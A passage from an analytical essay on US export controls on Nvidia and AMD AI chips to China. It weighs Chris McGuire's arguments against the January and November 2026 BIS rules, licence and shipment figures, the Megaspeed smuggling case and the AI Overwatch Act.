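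The record since 2022 is a bigger problem for McGuire. He said in December 2025 that Chinese models were only several months behind American ones. That is a small gap if computing power decides the contest and Huawei makes 4 percent as much of it as Nvidia. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in 2026 that the gap had narrowed during three years of tightening controls. It cited Chinese models' rise from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models. That figure partly reflects price, since developers may choose a cheaper model that is somewhat worse.

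McGuire answers that the shortage will hurt more as models need more computing power. He said on ChinaTalk that he thought China might keep DeepSeek competitive for another year or two by giving it most of the available chips, but not for longer. If he is right, the gap should widen in 2027 and 2028.

Better algorithms may delay this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing power its training uses. McGuire's figure of 4.2 times a year for the growth of the largest training runs probably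 depends on such outside estimates.

If H200s reach 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 30,000 of them could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about fourteen weeks. China already has many times that much computing power, so a shortage of chips would not by itself stop a Chinese company from training such a model.

But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and Phillips-Robins notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research. A company with more chips can therefore try more ideas, as well as serve more customers. This supports McGuire's conclusion that chips matter a great deal, but it also makes it harder to explain how China could match the United States in algorithms, as he says it does, while being so short of chips.

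### Keeping China on American technology

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, rejects the idea that selling chips is soft on China. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). "I want the US to win this AI race." According to Bloomberg's *White House AI Czar Defends Trump Approach to China (Video)* (2025), he argues that the US should sell China "deprecated" chips and get the world to use an American AI "stack", the hardware, software and services that AI runs on. Howard Lutnick has talked of getting China "addicted" to that stack, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

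McGuire told reporters that he shares the goal of spreading American technology but disagrees about what counts as the American stack, which he defines as American chips in American clouds running American models. Nvidia chips in an Alibaba data center running DeepSeek would help two Chinese companies compete with American ones. His argument is a good reply if the aim is to win customers around the world, since AI companies and cloud providers compete for them too.

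That reply is weaker against the argument about Chinese programmers. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, while Huawei's chips need a different one. ITIF argues that switching is slow and costly, so developers who leave CUDA may never come back. Selling Nvidia chips to China would keep more Chinese developers on CUDA and slow the growth of Huawei's software.

That would not necessarily give Washington much power over China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, compares AI chips to generators rather than a public utility. A utility can cut off a customer's electricity, but if Washington blocked further sales, China could keep using the chips it already had.

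### Revenue and Huawei's market

Sales to China would also bring in money for research. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the American market is too small on its own to pay for developing new generations of chips. It points to the $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia reported after the government restricted the H20.

At the CFR briefing, Rush Doshi replied that Nvidia could earn the same revenue by selling its chips to American companies. His argument is more convincing for the H200, which American companies also buy, than for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. It also depends on chips staying scarce. If Nvidia could sell every H200 at home for the same price, it would have little reason to accept a 25 percent charge on sales to China. It presumably expects higher prices in China, extra sales or a lasting place in that market.

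If chips stay scarce, selling more to China could leave fewer for American companies. McGuire raised this concern at the briefing. He later described the benefits of selling as "modest commercial gains for a handful of US chip companies" and weighed them against stronger Chinese competition for every other American technology company.

ITIF's other argument is that a ban protects Huawei from its strongest competitor. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that cutting off American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively. A ban can't raise Huawei's output much in the short run, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill and is short of memory. Over several years, though, the extra profit could pay for better chips, and more Chinese developers would learn to use Huawei's chips.

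McGuire thinks Beijing can protect Huawei whatever Washington does. It can make sure Chinese companies buy every domestic chip, then let them buy Nvidia's as well. ITIF's own account of the H20 supports him, because Beijing told companies not to buy the chip after Washington allowed the sales. Michael Horowitz, another CFR fellow, said trying to drive out Chinese competitors by flooding their market had failed in every other industry for twenty or thirty years.

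### Why China turned down the H20

China's refusal of the H20 may mean that it doesn't need American chips. ITIF says China has surplus computing power, and puts its share of the world's capacity at about a quarter, compared with 44 percent for the United States. These shares are very different from the Atlantic Council's, probably because ITIF counts data centers of all kinds. But ITIF also says Chinese companies badly want the H200, which suggests that any spare capacity China has isn't the kind they need.

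McGuire considers China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. He argues that China was so short of both H20s and domestic chips that it could have used H20s without taking any sales from domestic ones. He also doubts the official explanation that the H20 was a security risk, because China still seemed to want Blackwell chips, which could contain the same hidden weaknesses. He allows that China's leaders may instead overestimate how many chips their own companies can make. Officials in an authoritarian system, he said, have little incentive to correct them.

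Doshi also thinks China was bargaining, and noted that the tactic worked, since China was offered the H200 after refusing the H20. The newsletter AI Central reported that Chinese customs officers were told in January 2026 to block the H200 too. China may have been holding out for Blackwell, as Doshi and Horowitz had predicted. But if every refusal counts as a bid for something better, it is hard to see what evidence could show that a refusal was sincere.

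Bresnick's explanation fits both refusals better. He thinks China wants to build up its own chip industry while keeping access to the foreign chips it can't yet replace. According to reports he cites, officials told AI companies to use Chinese chips for inference and were considering allowing H200s for advanced research. The H20 is mainly good for inference, so China had less reason to want it. If he is right, Beijing is likely to ration American chips even when Washington is willing to sell them, and it would not want as many as three million H200s in a year.

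### Renting chips instead

Jessica Brandt, a CFR fellow, suggested at the briefing that American companies rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips. The companies could cut off a customer at any time, and it would be harder for the customer to pass the computing power on to others without the companies noticing. Each renewal would also be a chance to negotiate. Both Nvidia and American cloud companies would earn money. Brandt didn't expect either renting or selling to stop China from developing its own chips.

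McGuire had made a similar point on ChinaTalk, saying that in a war the United States could immediately shut China out of American clouds but couldn't take back chips that China owned. He left open whether renting is a good idea, given the military uses of AI. Export rules already allowed renting when he wrote his December article, and Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in other countries.

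Renting chips to China instead of selling them would prevent some of the harms McGuire predicts. China could not use rented American chips to build its own cloud business, and it would lose access to them in a war. But renting would do little to stop Chinese models from catching up, because a company that trains a model on rented chips can keep the model after the rental ends.

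## The January 2026 rule and what became of the sales

On January 13, 2026, the Trump administration turned its December announcement about the H200 into a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell such chips to China, but it would now judge each application separately if the chip and the sale met certain conditions.

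### What the rule requires

To qualify under the rule, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X barely does. The day after the rule came out, Trump imposed the promised 25 percent import duty on chips in two narrow ranges, one of them with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H200 and the MI325X are the only chips that meet the rule's limits and are subject to the duty.

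McGuire misstates these limits. He writes that a chip may have a TPP below 21,000 or a bandwidth below 6,500, but the rule requires both. The difference matters for the B30A, the reduced Blackwell chip that Trump had refused to release. It has less bandwidth than the H200, so under McGuire's wording it would meet the limits whatever its TPP. Under the actual rule, it would also need a TPP below 21,000, and Nvidia would need to have been selling it to American customers.

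The rule also caps Nvidia's H200 shipments to China at 50 percent of the number it has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. McGuire estimates that this allows about a million H200s, and possibly another million H100s. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates 850,000 H200s, because it assumes that 15 percent of the two million Nvidia had sold went outside the United States. Adding the MI325X brings its total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the administration also licensed the H100 and other chips that meet the limits.

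Exporters must certify several other things:

- The sale will not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons of mass destruction uses, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
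- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment.

### McGuire's objection

McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent." He writes that it would probably block most or all sales if BIS applied it faithfully, and would do nothing about the risks that led to the controls if BIS applied it loosely.

Under the supply condition, Nvidia must promise that American customers will lose nothing. It is hard to see how it could do so honestly, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce worldwide and making more H200s for China is likely to take memory from other chips. CNAS adds that SK Hynix, which has about 60 percent of the HBM market, had already sold everything it would make in 2026, and that TSMC's chief executive had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. But McGuire thinks the Commerce Department would find it difficult, if not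 impossible, to prove that such a promise was knowingly false. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) points out that American companies whose orders arrive late can at least complain to BIS, but chip manufacturers have no reason to report how they divide up their capacity.

The conditions on users are also hard to enforce. McGuire expects the main buyers to be companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have documented relationships with China's military and security services. IAPS argues that BIS would have almost no leverage over them after delivery. The H200 has no "kill-switch", and a company that has just bought hundreds of thousands of chips may not mind if BIS blocks further sales.

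BIS says in the rule that it will routinely check the certifications, and Mayer Brown reports that Congress was about to give BIS at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on who uses advanced chips. That could pay for more investigators, but they would still have trouble finding out who uses a data center in China. The cap should be much easier to enforce, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold in the United States and every shipment to China has to pass through an American laboratory. However, CNAS notes that the administration can change the rule at any time and approve sales above the cap.

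Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy in a bureau statement, saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." According to the rule, its conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Jensen Huang later gave the Senate a similar standard in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), saying that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

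The cap meets Huang's standard, since China can get at most half as many of each chip as American customers, but not McGuire's, which is to keep the American lead as large as possible. CNAS also opposes the sales, though it acknowledges that the lead would still widen if US computing power kept tripling every year and exports to China stayed fixed.

### The Blackwell precedent

McGuire worries that the administration will apply the same formula to better chips. He calculates that China could buy 2.5 million Blackwell GB300s in 2027 if the administration let Nvidia sell half as many there as it had sold in the United States. The January rule doesn't allow this, so BIS would have to write a new one. But a cap set as a share of American purchases grows whenever Americans buy more chips, even if China's own production does not keep up.

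McGuire's percentages seem to be wrong, including the 250 percent increase he expected from a million H200s in 2026. Adding a million to the 650,000 H200 equivalents in his median scenario would bring the total to 254 percent of the original figure, an increase of 154 percent. He may have given the new total as the increase.

He may instead have started from a lower estimate of Chinese output. CNAS expected China to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, and a million more would increase that by about 256 percent. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is more than twice as high.

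For the GB300s, McGuire gives an increase of "over 1000%". Each of their B300 processors has nearly seven times the processing power of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so 2.5 million would equal about 17 million 950s. His median scenario has Huawei making two million 950s in 2027. The B300s would therefore increase the total by roughly 850 percent, to roughly 950 percent of the original. "Over 1000%" is closer to the second figure, which suggests that McGuire again gave the new total as the increase, although these inputs are too rough to be sure. The correction weakens his argument only slightly, because China would still install more than nine times as much computing power as Huawei could supply.

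### Licences and deliveries

BIS approved the sale of just under 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

The number approved is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, so BIS may well have enforced the cap. It seems to have been more lenient about the buyers, approving 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. All three are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. The outcome was therefore between the two McGuire had described. BIS turned down or left undecided roughly three quarters of the chips, but it licensed large sales to the kind of buyer he had warned about.

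The applications also suggest that McGuire's example of three million H200s was a realistic guess at demand, although some applications may have covered the same orders.

Very few of the chips reached mainland China. McGuire said in May that licenses for 750,000 H200s were stalled on the Chinese side. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had since received about 10,000 H200s each. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Beijing was approving imports case by case, and each company had to keep most of the chips the US allowed it to buy outside the mainland. US rules make it hard to send those chips to Chinese-owned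 data centers in other countries, but they treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips can go there. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25 and had no current plans to send more. She did not explain why.

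Kress did not say how many chips that was. IAPS had estimated that the 25 percent charge could raise at most $6.75 billion on 900,000 chips, which implies a price of $30,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s. The table counts every chip as an H200 and compares each quantity with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

| Chips for China | Number | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
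|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell, December to May | 3.4 million | 386 percent |
| BIS approved, December to May | 880,000 | 100 percent |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November | 600,000 | 68 percent |
| Nvidia sold, August to October (calculated from revenue) | 80,000 | 9 percent |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 each, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold yet, or the number of chips, which comes from a Reuters report, may be too high.

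McGuire forecast what would happen if China got millions of H200s, so the stall does not refute his forecast. The stall meant the sales had added little to China's computing power by November. That could change quickly, because Beijing could let the chips in Hong Kong across the border at any time.

McGuire's view that Beijing was bargaining looks weaker than it did in 2025. Washington offered the H200, a much better chip than the H20, and Beijing kept most H200s out for most of a year. Keeping them out was expensive for Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement notice in October listed H200s at 437,350 yuan each, more than $60,000, and that one mainland quote for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year.

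Beijing may still have been holding out for Blackwell chips. In January, CNAS suggested that China's vague restrictions could give Beijing leverage before a planned summit with Trump and protect demand for Huawei's chips. But letting in about 10,000 H200s per company looks more like rationing, as Bresnick's explanation of the earlier refusals would predict.

The stall also weakens the administration's case. As McGuire had argued, Nvidia cannot take much business from Huawei if Beijing decides how many Nvidia chips may enter the country. The U.S. government's 25 percent share of $2.4 billion would be about $600 million, less than a tenth of the maximum IAPS had estimated.

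### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also use American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad. By one estimate, these provide almost half of China's AI computing power. McGuire's percentages compare the H200s only with chips made in China, so his baseline is probably too low. If smuggled and rented chips also made up almost half of what China added in 2026, the baseline in his median scenario would rise from 650,000 H200 equivalents to about 1.25 million. A million H200s would then add 80 percent to it instead of 154 percent. This calculation is rough because the estimate covers all the computing power China uses, not just one year's additions.

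The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. It allegedly served as a front for Chinese interests and diverted chips to China. McGuire describes the case in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), relying largely on reporting by the New York Times. In October 2023, the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers, had never run a data center, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to become its main customer.

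None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. If Alibaba remotely used chips located in Southeast Asia, they would have added to China's computing power without entering the country. Investigators have not yet determined what Megaspeed did with the chips or what Nvidia knew. House Democrats have also asked for records on whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

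Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions, may have been one of them. Aivres can buy the chips without a licence because the export rules do not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

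### The November rule

The administration tightened the rules on November 16, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Chinese companies can still rent chips to run recommendation systems for shops and social media.

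The rule counts an aggregate TPP above 12 million as a large amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centers, because the rule counts those centers together.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad through shell companies, as Huawei did at TSMC.

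McGuire calls the rule "a positive step" and writes that it prohibits China from renting large quantities of chips it may not buy. That slightly overstates the rule's effect, since BIS will consider licence applications case by case. A Chinese company now needs American permission to rent 800 H200s in Malaysia, where the operator could cut off its access. This is odd, given that BIS has licensed Tencent to own up to 150,000 chips, which the US government could not switch off.

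### Congress and Huang's testimony

Congress is close to blocking the Blackwell sales that McGuire warned about. The AI Overwatch Act began in December 2025 as a bill to give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed advanced chips for China. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's annual defense bill in July, according to *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026). The act would now ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include it in the final defense package, and his was the last agreement needed from lawmakers, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

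McGuire expects the AI Overwatch Act to pass by the end of the year, along with the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. The AI Overwatch Act would stop the administration from extending the January formula to Blackwell for at least 18 months, but it would leave H200 sales to case-by-case licensing. The reported plan that worried McGuire in 2025 would have released top chips to China after the same delay.

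Also on December 3, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. In his written statement, he said Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

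Two days later, McGuire wrote in response that the hearings had revealed "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, whether or not the company knew what Megaspeed was doing. He added that they had shown the danger of relying on private companies to enforce export controls. The January rule relies heavily on such companies because it has exporters vouch for their Chinese customers.

McGuire's main complaint was that Huang could not or would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to find out how many chips went to each data center in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The committee also wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.
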